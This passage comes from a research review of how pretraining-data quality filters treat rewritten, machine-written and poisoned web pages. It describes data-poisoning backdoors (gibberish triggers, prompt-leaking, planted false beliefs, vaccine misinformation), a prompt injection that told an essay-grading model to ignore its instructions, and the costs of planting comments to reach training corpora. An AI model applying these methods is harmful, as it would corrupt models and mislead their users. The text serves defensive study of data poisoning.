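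Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a model on their rewritten pages, so their results don't show whether the pages that crossed the threshold would have been good training text. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, did train models on rewritten pages, though their aim was to get more training data, not to study attacks. They started with 72 billion tokens of web text that had been deduplicated and filtered by rules, but not by a quality filter. A small language model rewrote the pages, and DCLM's fastText classifier selected the highest-scoring pages from both the originals and the rewrites.

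They trained the rewriter by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each attempt. One reward was how much the rewrite raised the page's score from DataMan, a model that rates text on 13 criteria such as coherence and novelty. Three others measured how closely the rewrite matched the original in meaning, structure and length.

Of the rewritten pages that passed, 63.5% came from originals that DCLM's filter would have rejected. Language models trained on an even mix of good originals and good rewrites scored 3.7% to 14.5% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on originals alone. Rewriting only pages that had failed the filter preserved 77% of that gain.

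When the team removed the faithfulness rewards, the DataMan score climbed quickly to a high level, but the rewritten pages became less similar to the originals in meaning, structure and length. Optimizing for the quality score alone also lost most of the benefit of rewriting. A model with 400 million parameters trained on these pages scored 19.5 on DCLM's scale of 0 to 100, compared with 19.0 for the originals alone and 21.7 for the full method.

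One of the methods Yu and Xiong compared against is close to what Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did. It prompts a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral, to rephrase pages in Wikipedia style. Here 42.5% of the rewrites that passed came from originals that would have failed. The effect on the trained models was poor:

| Size of trained model | Originals only | Originals plus Wikipedia-style rewrites |
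|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 34.0 |

Yu and Xiong suspect that the Wikipedia-style text was too uniform and had lost too much of the originals. A stronger rewriter, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, might have done better. Still, this experiment comes closest to supplying the half missing from the earlier one, and it suggests that Wikipedia style gets pages past a filter more reliably than it improves them.

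### A small classifier copies its teacher's generosity

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also wanted to know whether the fault lay in the small classifier or in its teacher, the large model whose ratings it learned to predict. They asked master's students in a language-processing course to rate 100 documents by the same additive criteria as the FineWeb-Edu prompt, with three students rating each document independently. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a slightly newer version of the model that rated pages for FineWeb-Edu.

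The choice of documents probably inflates that gap. The candidates were the pages whose classifier scores had changed most under rewriting, where an automatic rating is most likely to be wrong. From these, the pair drew a sample with the large model's ratings spread evenly across the scale. High ratings are rare on the web, where the average is about 1.2, and a high rating is more likely than most to be partly luck. A second rater would tend to mark such pages lower even if neither rater was generous overall. The figure of 0.77 therefore can't be applied to web pages in general. The paper also does not compare human ratings of the original and rewritten versions of the same page, which would have shown directly how much of the gain was deserved.

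Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, ran a larger comparison between people and models, with the same prompt serving as the annotators' guidelines. They took 511 documents that FineWeb-Edu's large model had rated, 100 at each score from 0 to 4 and the 11 they could find at 5. Three of the fifteen annotators rated each document. Some annotators had misunderstood the written guidelines in a pilot without training, so the team held a training session before the main study. A majority of the three then agreed on 78.5% of documents. All ratings of a document fell within two points of each other in 86% of cases, though two points is a wide margin on a scale of 0 to 5.

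The stronger language models ranked documents well, judged against these human ratings. Gemma 3 27B ranked them best but was relatively poor at matching the human scores themselves. A model can therefore score pages too high and still rank them sensibly.

What the small classifier takes over from its teacher follows from how a regression works. Write the teacher's rating of a page as

$$t = h + b + \varepsilon,$$

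where $h$ is the rating that careful people would give, $b$ is the teacher's usual excess for pages of that kind, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages to zero. A regression fitted by least squares predicts the average rating among pages with similar embeddings. Over 410,000 training pages the random errors largely cancel, and the prediction comes out near $h + b$. More training pages would not help, because the excess is in all of them.

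This fits another result from Ali and colleagues, whose small classifiers agreed with the human ordering slightly better, on average, than the large models that had supplied their training ratings. The team credits the change from whole-number to continuous scores and the strength of the embedding model. Random noise in the ratings turns out to be a minor problem, although Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz worried that it would make the small model's task even harder than its teacher's. Bias in the ratings does carry over to the small model.

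The effect of the bias $b$ depends on whether it is the same for every page. If the teacher adds 0.77 to every score, the order of the pages doesn't change, and a filter that keeps the top 10% selects the same text. A filter with a fixed threshold of 3, however, now admits pages that people would rate 2.23. An attacker gains far more if $b$ is larger for some styles than for others, because rewriting a page in a favored style then also raises its rank.

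There is some evidence that the teacher matters in this way. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *classifiers.fineweb_edu*, the NemoCurator Mixtral classifier was trained on the same text samples as FineWeb-Edu's classifier but with different ratings. Both use the same embedding model, yet Wikipedia style raised the NemoCurator classifier's average score by 0.43 and FineWeb-Edu's by 0.30. The different ratings are the obvious explanation, although the two teams may also have trained their classifiers differently.

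### Nonsense at the top of the ranking

DCLM's filter learned from a reference set and ordinary web text, so it had no teacher model whose preferences it could copy. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a similar fastText classifier on the same sources and read the pages it ranked highest and lowest.

They found many well-formed texts, particularly ones that resembled news articles, among the pages that the classifier gave a 0% chance of being high quality. Their example lists donations by fashion and cosmetics companies during the COVID-19 pandemic, including $50,000 from one firm to a World Health Organization fund and 1,000 mask covers from another. Many of the pages rated 100% were noisy or nonsensical scripts, and the example they print ranked first. They rechecked their code and concluded that the classifier really did behave this way.

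They offer two explanations. News is common on the web but nearly absent from the positive examples, so the classifier may have learned to treat a news style as a sign of low quality. The positive examples also contain a lot of code and mathematics, which are rarer in web text. A small classifier can learn to associate symbols with the positive examples, but it can't distinguish meaningful symbols from meaningless ones.

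The appendix gives examples but no counts, so the frequency of either error is unknown. Seo and colleagues also had a reason to look for failures, because they were proposing a rival filter based on how common a document's words are. A filter can be badly wrong about individual pages and still help on average. In their own benchmark tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 7.1 with a fastText filter trained on books and Wikipedia instead of DCLM's sources, and 5.8 with no extra filter.

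The pages scoring 0% are less surprising given DCLM's threshold. The top 10% of its web text starts at a score of 0.018, a figure that Yu and Xiong reused in their own work. The other 90% of pages therefore score under 2%, and many of them must be decent writing. In the fastText formula, a score of 0.018 corresponds to a mean word weight of about −4.0, where 0 would mean an even chance. A page can therefore pass even when the classifier rates it as overwhelmingly likely to be ordinary web text.

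The nonsense at 100% is the more worrying result, and a study of French web text found something similar with a different kind of classifier. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) compared a quality classifier trained only on French with one trained on many languages. Both used the same multilingual embedding model. One page consisted of real French words in a plausible order but had no meaning. Its first sentence was something like "This way in which the person has a bottle of life in the", ending there with a full stop. The French classifier scored the page 0.996, while the multilingual one scored it 0.02.

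That page is an extreme case, because they picked it from those whose rank changed most between the two classifiers. For a fairer test, they had another model, Qwen3-32B, write 10,000 texts of grammatical nonsense, joined together to match the lengths of real web pages. They scored these against 10,000 random pages. The multilingual classifier's advantage appeared again in French, was much weaker in Spanish and did not hold in Chinese.

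Turki and colleagues suggest that embeddings shared across languages help a classifier check whether a text is coherent. But the French classifier had the same embeddings, so the difference must come from the training examples, which were more varied for the multilingual classifier. Another of their examples also suggests that form affects the score. A school essay on poetry, with its parts labelled introduction, thesis, antithesis and conclusion, scored 0.13 with the French classifier and 0.999 with the multilingual one. The team acknowledges that the multilingual classifier may have learned the formatting of Wikipedia articles and chatbot training data instead of a general sense of quality.

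Grammar is probably what this nonsense had and the rejected poisons in *Winter Soldier* lacked.

### False facts and planted instructions

A large language model can read the pages it rates, so it might mark down a false claim that a small classifier would miss, but the evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), language models scored flawed answers to 50 questions alongside clean ones. Factual errors caused some of the sharpest falls in score, and models with a suitable prompt did not simply give longer answers higher scores. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) changed more and more of the facts in answers to 100 questions. With RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit, GPT-4o-mini's scores fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2 as the errors accumulated, but language models that simply gave a verdict tracked the errors less reliably.

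In both experiments, judges evaluated answers to questions. The FineWeb-Edu prompt instead awards points for relevance, coherence, suitability for schoolchildren and clear writing, and none of its five criteria mentions accuracy.

A model that rates text can also follow commands hidden in it. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested this by adding a line to exam essays that told the grading model to ignore its instructions and award the highest mark. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16. The grading prompt contained no protection against such commands, and the paper recommends adding a rule against obeying anything in the text being graded.

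Planted instructions would have limited use against FineWeb-Edu. Its large model rated only a random sample of pages, and the regression that scores the rest can't follow instructions. An attacker would need enough planted pages in that sample to shift a regression fitted to hundreds of thousands of others. A pipeline in which a language model reads and rates every page is more exposed, because an instruction planted in a page could raise that page's score. DataMan works roughly like this, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, the essay experiment used general-purpose models, and a model trained only to produce ratings may follow planted instructions less often.

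## Which kinds of text the filters favour, and by how much

The rewriting experiments measured how a change of style affects one page's score. To see a filter's effect on a whole corpus, researchers compare the mix of documents that enters it with the mix that leaves. One of the clearest such measurements concerns exam questions. Developers would rather keep such questions out of training data, as they would poison, because training on a benchmark's questions gives a model a score that overstates its ability.

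### Exam questions hidden among ordinary pages

*Gaperon* used four classifiers to rank 100,000 documents, of which 99,965 were FineWeb pages and 35 were made from benchmark questions. Each of these 35 short documents contained a question, the answer choices and the solution. Fifteen of the questions came from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and 10 from GPQA (graduate-level science).

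DCLM's classifier put all 25 of the MMLU and GSM8K documents in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would raise the questions' share of the corpus about twentyfold, the maximum possible at that cutoff. The 10% cutoff that DCLM used for its own corpus would raise it tenfold. The sample is small, but if the true survival rate at the 5% cutoff were below 89%, all 25 documents would survive less than one time in twenty. The increase at that cutoff is therefore probably more than 17-fold for questions like these.

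FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions consistently high, though less so than DCLM's. The team attributes both results to the classifiers' training data. The prompt used to produce FineWeb-Edu's ratings favoured text useful for teaching schoolchildren, and exam questions with worked solutions fit that description. DCLM's positive examples are mostly short questions with direct answers and a little reasoning, the same form as benchmark items.

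The team's own classifier did not noticeably favour the exam questions. To build it, they had Llama 3.1 70B rate 500,000 documents, half English and half French, as low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general audience. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. How much a filter raises the share of exam-style text therefore depends heavily on the quality criteria its developers choose.

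This choice may have lowered the finished Gaperon models' benchmark scores. They did worse than most models of similar size, although a language model acting as judge preferred the text they wrote. The team also considers other causes, such as the data mix late in training. In a small pilot, models trained on the 10% of pages that the Gaperon classifier rated highest did about as well as models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

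None of the 35 documents contained a wrong answer, but DCLM's classifier would very likely rank a worked solution with the wrong result as high as a correct one, because truth barely affects a fastText score.

### Leaked questions in real training data

The same team looked for this effect in the training data of two generations of the Allen Institute's models. They searched for the exact text of every MMLU question and found 24% of the questions in OLMo 2's data, compared with 1% in OLMo 1's. OLMo 2's data included the DCLM corpus, which had been filtered with DCLM's classifier. That corpus contains pages from a website that had published a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations.

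The filter is only one possible cause of the increase. The two training sets came from different corpora, built from different crawls with different rules, and copies of the questions may have been more common in the later corpus. The search also misses copies with altered formatting and counts stock questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", that could have come from other sources.

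It is also unclear how much the leaked questions helped OLMo 2. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in its training data than on the rest. However, an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, whose developers had assembled their own web data, showed the same gap, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a gap of 8.4 points. These questions may be easier than the others, or copies of them may have reached every model.

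### Whose writing the older filters kept

Between 2022 and 2024, several studies examined filters of the GPT-3 and LLaMA type. The specific preferences they found are now mostly out of date, because the newer open corpora use different reference sets. The studies remain useful because they looked at who had written the text and whether its sources were reliable.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher on average. Each effect was modest. For example, where local home values were twice as high, the average score was one percentage point higher. The school and neighbourhood variables together explained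 14% of the variation between schools.

Things a writer can choose made more difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. In a separate test on 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the assigned topic predicted an essay's quality score far better than the examiners' mark did. Essays on the baseline topic scored 67 points lower than essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

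The same team also compared 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable with 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. The two groups' score distributions did not differ significantly ($p = 0.085$). With samples this large, that $p$-value implies that the shares of the two groups passing any given threshold differ by at most about two percentage points. GPT-3's filter would therefore have kept unreliable news about as often as reliable news. News in general scored well with this classifier because most of the popular sites in its reference set were news outlets.

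Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, ran ten filters on a random page from each of 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator, and measured what would remain if a developer kept only the top 10%. A GPT-3-style classifier kept 27% of pages from news and media sites, 2.7 times the overall rate. A LLaMA-style classifier, trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, kept 28%, and one trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32%. The GPT-3-style classifier also kept 38% of pages by people who called themselves correspondents, and put 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom 10%.

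Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even when the topic was the same. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. One likely reason is that organisations' pages are shorter and more repetitive. Asian websites often scored low, more because of language filters than quality classifiers. Some language filters mistook English pages containing foreign names or translated passages for pages in another language.

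### Topics and formats in current corpora

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured which kinds of text the quality classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM favour. They started with 200 billion tokens of web text that had already been through rule-based filtering and deduplication. Using small classifiers trained to copy Llama 3.1 405B's labels, they assigned every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. For each quality classifier, they then kept the highest-scoring pages until they had about 30 billion tokens. That is 15% of the total, so the enrichment factor cannot exceed 6.7.

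| Kind of page | Share of corpus before filtering | Factor with FineWeb-Edu | Factor with DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology (topic) | 4.1% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Health (topic) | 6.5% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Games (topic) | 3.0% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge articles (format) | 3.6% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Question-and-answer forums (format) | 0.8% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
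| Creative writing (format) | 1.9% | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Comment sections (format) | 8.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| News articles (format) | 9.0% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Spam and advertisements (format) | 2.2% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product pages (format) | 11.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| User reviews (format) | 1.9% | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both of these classifiers reduce the share of news, which the older filters increased, and DCLM's reduces it more. Seo and colleagues likewise found well-formed news articles at the bottom of a similar classifier's ranking. A new reference set therefore reversed one of the older filters' strongest preferences, and the next reference set may change it again.

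These factors also affect where an attacker would do best to place a claim. Under DCLM's filter, a false claim about a product would fare badly on a product page, but question-and-answer threads survive about 13 times as often. The attacker might not get all of that advantage, because pages in the two formats differ in much more than layout. Comment sections are also a promising place for poisoned text, since anyone can write in them. DCLM's filter raises their share by half, while FineWeb-Edu's cuts it by about half. Neither filter eliminates spam and advertisements, which keep 60% of their original share under DCLM's.

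Wettig and colleagues tested how much of the classifiers' value comes from these broad preferences. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on pages drawn at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats as each filter's selection. Matching FineWeb-Edu's proportions gave 84% of the benchmark gain from the full filter, while matching DCLM's gave only 35%. Much of what FineWeb-Edu measures as educational value is therefore a page's topic and format, while DCLM's classifier does more to separate pages of the same topic and format.

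### Reference sets that language models wrote

Some developers now use text written by language models as their examples of good writing. DCLM and Dolma 3 use collections of chatbot conversations.

*GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 10 trillion tokens that a team at IBM selected from FineWeb with the help of a new fastText classifier. Of the classifier's 200,000 positive training documents, 190,000 came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by the language model Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational quality. The 200,000 negative documents were web pages that the larger model had rated 1 or 2.

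Such a classifier gives higher scores to text with phrases that are common in Mixtral's prose and rare on poorly rated web pages. An attacker can produce text with these phrases by having Mixtral, or a model that writes like it, write the page.

GneissWeb combines this classifier with DCLM's and with other tests, including one for readability. For a text with $W$ words, $M$ of which have at most three letters, and $S$ sentences, the readability score is

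$$\frac{W + M}{S}.$$

The filter treats a high score as a sign that text is hard to read. A text whose sentences average 20 words, 8 of them short, scores 28. Halving the sentence length lowers the score to 14. A language model can easily write shorter sentences on request, so this test is unlikely to stop poison that an attacker generates with one. It may be better at catching long strings of words without full stops.

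### How machine-written text fares

Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style with a language model raised their average score in all 26 topics tested, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that DCLM's classifier kept Poison Fountain's text more often than real pages. Both results concern text in a well-organised, explanatory style, and generated text in other styles doesn't seem to have the same advantage. If filters favoured machine-written text in general, its share should be higher in filtered corpora than in the raw web.

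Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, collected more than a million YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were in wide use. They had 35 language models write comments on the same videos. The setups ranged from one model writing all the comments for a video to up to about 15 models each writing about a different aspect of it, such as a technical comparison or an in-joke.

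The team joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and ran them through a pipeline modelled on GneissWeb's and NVIDIA's. The pipeline removed duplicates, hard-to-read text and text that a language model found too predictable or too surprising. Human comments and the most varied generated comments survived at higher rates than the other generated comments. Educational-value scores were low and about the same for all groups. A separate quality classifier put most comments from the simpler generated versions in its middle tier, while the human comments were spread more widely across the tiers.

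In this test the pipeline did not give machine-written text an advantage over human text. Variety helped text survive, so an attacker who floods a site with comments from a single model may get fewer of them through. The comparison favoured the human comments, because Tripto and colleagues had already removed spam, toxic comments and very long comments from that sample and kept only top-ranked comments on each video. The machine-written comments also imitated YouTube users, which an attacker who knew how the filters work would avoid. The study did not train a language model from scratch on the comments that survived.

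There is good evidence that more machine-written text is entering the pipelines. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, sampled 117,069 English-language sites from Common Crawl, ran a detector for machine-written text on 15 pages from each, and classified each site by its pages' combined scores. This method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of sites from 2014, before modern language models existed. The share of sites that were mostly machine-written rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. He and Govindan consider these figures lower bounds because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models.

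*The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports a similar rise for web text in South Slavic languages. The researchers inspected the 250 most frequent sites in each corpus by hand and removed those with low-quality or automatically generated content. The removed sites held 1% of the texts in the 2021 and 2022 crawls and 15% in a 2024 crawl. The researchers think text generators are the likely cause, although their count also includes low-quality pages that people may have written.

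Neither study measured machine-written text before and after a learned quality filter, and it seems no one has published such a measurement for a whole corpus. He and Govindan used only Dolma's rule-based filters, which they needed to exclude pages without continuous prose. They also counted sites, so the share of pages or tokens could be quite different.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20% of the pages entering a filter are machine-written and the filter keeps them at twice the rate of other pages. They then make up $0.4/(0.4 + 0.8)$, or a third, of the output. Whether current filters favour machine-written pages this strongly is unknown. Most of these pages are probably harmless, but they would make a poisoned page written by a language model harder to pick out by its style.

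### What developers gain from filtering

Developers accept these preferences because filtering improves their models. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, included a control that most studies lack. They scored pages from C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl from 2019, with the classifier that Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on different parts of the corpus and compared them on question-answering tasks.

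Removing the worst-scoring 9% of the text raised average performance by 2.5%, and removing the worst 27% raised it by 1.2%. Removing the best-scoring 27% instead lowered performance by 3.1%. Both 27% cuts left the same amount of training text, so the difference in performance came from which end of the ranking was removed. The scores therefore help identify which pages are useful for training, though this result comes from an older classifier and small models.

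Quality filtering did not help with every kind of question. Performance on questions about books fell at every level of filtering and rose when the team removed the best-scoring text instead. Documents that another classifier had marked as toxic had higher quality scores on average than the rest, partly because books contain both good prose and strong language. Models trained on quality-filtered text produced toxic output more often than the model trained on unfiltered text.

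The two newer classifiers also improved results in Wettig and colleagues' tests. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 51.6% without a learned filter, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 55.1% with DCLM's. The team then set a token quota for each combination of topic and format and kept the pages the classifier scored highest in each, in effect giving each kind of page its own threshold. This raised accuracy to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 56.1% with DCLM's. GneissWeb similarly sets readability thresholds by category, so that it does not discard good pages about science or medicine for being hard to read.

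With separate thresholds, quotas rather than the classifier determine how much of the corpus is about science or games. The skew shrinks only if the quotas are chosen to reduce it. Wettig and colleagues chose theirs to improve scores on two benchmarks, and the resulting mix was more skewed than FineWeb-Edu's for some categories. Their quotas set science and technology pages at 6.1 times their natural share and academic writing at 6.3 times, compared with 3.8 and 3.6 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone. Poisoned pages in those categories would face a lower threshold than with the classifier alone.

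A developer could instead set each topic's quota to its natural share, which would remove the skew between topics. But pages in the favoured style would still outrank others on the same topic.

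## Simulated poisoning attacks followed from web page to trained model

A poisoned page does harm only if it gets through the filters and still affects the model after training is finished. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the text predictor into a chatbot or software agent, can overwrite some of what the model learned earlier. Most researchers who simulate attacks test only one of these two conditions.

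### How little poison a model needs

The 250-document result in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* comes from poison inserted directly into the training data. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. To teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

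The team measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicates a noticeable collapse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The team did not filter these documents before training the models on them, and they also left post-training to later work. They did test a similar backdoor, which switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, and found that it slowly weakened with further pretraining on clean data. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

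The random tokens in the gibberish documents begin within the first 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens, which would probably make a filter more likely to reject them. An attacker could put a longer clean article first, so that the gibberish came after the part of the page that FineWeb-Edu's classifier reads, but the experiments did not include such documents.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) followed their poison through post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe conversations and trained them to prefer the better of two answers. The poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts in the formats of five existing chatbots. None of these formats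 matched the one the test models later used.

The gibberish backdoor survived post-training almost unchanged, and some poisoned models produced gibberish for every prompt containing the trigger. A backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions, also persisted. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it leaked more text than a handwritten extraction request did from clean models. Belief manipulation persisted too. The poison covered 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, with claims such as the Yangtze being longer than the Nile, and the models' answers shifted towards the planted ones on questions they had not seen in training.

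Safety training overwrote the jailbreak backdoor, which was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. However, the trigger still made some models write incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates, and it still worked with one poisoned token in 100,000.

They ran no filters, but they argue that the prompt-repeating and belief-manipulation poisons would pass most of them, since both are in plain English and lack the leftover markup that rule-based filters look for. They expect toxicity filters to catch some jailbreak examples, and perplexity filters may catch the gibberish. The argument is reasonable for the content of the poisons, but a simple rule could find the chat formatting around them.

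Zhang and colleagues also suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs to learn when such attacks succeed. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers in its pretraining data as a testbed for safety research.

### False claims in medical articles

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in the Pile, a popular training corpus. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, harmful content rose by 4.8%.

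TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at that dose, and that the models also produced more harmful text on medical subjects the poison had not covered. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, the poison would have had a real but small effect, since most of the wrong answers would have appeared without it.

More worryingly, the most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not reveal which models the researchers had poisoned, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work. The team is therefore developing a fact-checking system based on a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The system checks a model's answers after training, so it does not keep poison out of the corpus.

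The team also estimated that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This estimate keeps the poison's share of the training data at 0.001%. If the number of documents matters more than their share, as it does for the gibberish backdoor, a few thousand articles might be enough. That may not hold for vaccines, though, because so many accurate pages discuss them.

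Alber and colleagues replaced text inside a finished corpus, so their result does not show how many of the articles a filter would have admitted. A good share would probably have passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which more than doubles the share of health pages and quadruples the share of knowledge articles.

### Comments planted on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues measured the part of the attack that these studies skipped. They imagined an attacker who owns no websites but runs software that posts comments under other people's articles and blog posts. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen web page puts a poisoned document into the training corpus:

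$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered}).$$

The first factor is the chance that the page allows comments. The second is the chance that a comment on such a page remains in the text extracted from the crawler's saved copy. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

The team simulated the attack instead of posting on real websites, to avoid harming anyone. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and replaced the reader comments with their own questions and answers of about 37 words. They then ran the altered pages through Dolma 3's text extraction, rules, language filter and quality classifier. To check that automated posting works, they installed WordPress, which ran 85% of the pages with comments, on their own machines. With the default settings, the automated comments went through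 without an account and appeared in the extracted text.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from every million crawled |
|---|---|---|
| Page takes comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13%. Of those three stages, the quality filter removes the smallest share, about half of the pages that reach it.

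Dolma 3's rules and language filter keep about 15% of all documents, and its quality cut keeps 60% of those it ranks, so about 9% of documents would pass all these filters if the pipeline did not remove duplicates. The pages with planted comments passed at 5.5%, an enrichment factor of about 0.6, so by this rough estimate, filtering lowers the share of this kind of poison. Pages that kept their original comments also passed less often than average, at 7.2%, so most of the reduction comes from the kind of page that has a comment section.

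Graf and colleagues do not consider the gap between 5.5% and 7.2% significant. Even if the gap is real, replacing ordinary comments with adversarial text lowers the final inclusion rate only from about 0.18% to 0.13%.

Each comment lowers its page's score only slightly because 37 words are a small part of the text that the classifier scores. One of the team's test comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page containing it, which the topic classifier had labeled as education and jobs, scored only about 0.003 out of 1. Dolma 3's threshold for that topic is about 0.00001, so the page passed with a score almost 300 times the threshold.

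The team also tested whether an attacker could improve a comment by trial and error. They gave GPT-4.1 a goal, such as spreading a scientific falsehood, defaming a public figure or confusing a model about which company built it. GPT-4.1 wrote a comment, the pipeline processed a page containing it, and GPT-4.1 revised the comment using the results of earlier rounds. Survival did not rise significantly over successive rounds, because an attacker who controls only 37 words on somebody else's page has little influence over the score, however good the words are.

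Choosing the page should matter much more. At the measured rates, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Only 3.4% of those pages take comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments. The attacker could instead run the public filters on the host pages first and comment only on pages that pass. A few hundred comments would then be enough, if the crawler returned to those pages and the site owners left the comments up.

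It is less clear whether 250 such pages would plant a backdoor. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a 37-word comment has about 50. Matching the number of poisoned tokens would take about 8,400 comments in the corpus. Poisoned text might also work less well in such short pieces. Graf and colleagues did not train any models on backdoors.

The 0.13% estimate is too high for a random attempt. The team counted every page with a comment section, but in their breakdown by platform only 23% of such pages accept comments without an account. Counting only those would lower the figure to about 0.03%. Many sites also have spam protection that does not show in the saved page. The team's deduplication step made no difference to their sample, which came from a single snapshot. Deduplication across all of Dolma 3 would remove some poisoned pages, although it keeps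 the most recent version of each page, which is the most likely to contain a new comment.

The paper compares its 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3's documents. The comparison assumes a planted comment on every eligible page of the crawl. It shows roughly how much of the web is exposed, and no attacker would need to plant that many comments.

Online advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Of these slots, 93% were empty placeholders that a browser fills only when someone opens the page. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside frames whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. The little text outside the frames did not come from advertisers. An attack can therefore fail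 at text extraction, before any classifier scores it.

### What planted comments do to a model

The same team trained models to find out whether such comments have any effect. In this separate experiment, they set the amount of poison themselves, so it did not have to pass a filter. For each of three pairs of competitors (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the first company. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

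The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3's web text, with poison making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. For each test question, they checked which answer the model gave a higher probability: one that favoured the attacker's choice, or the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without poison gave the attacker's choice the higher probability a little over half the time.

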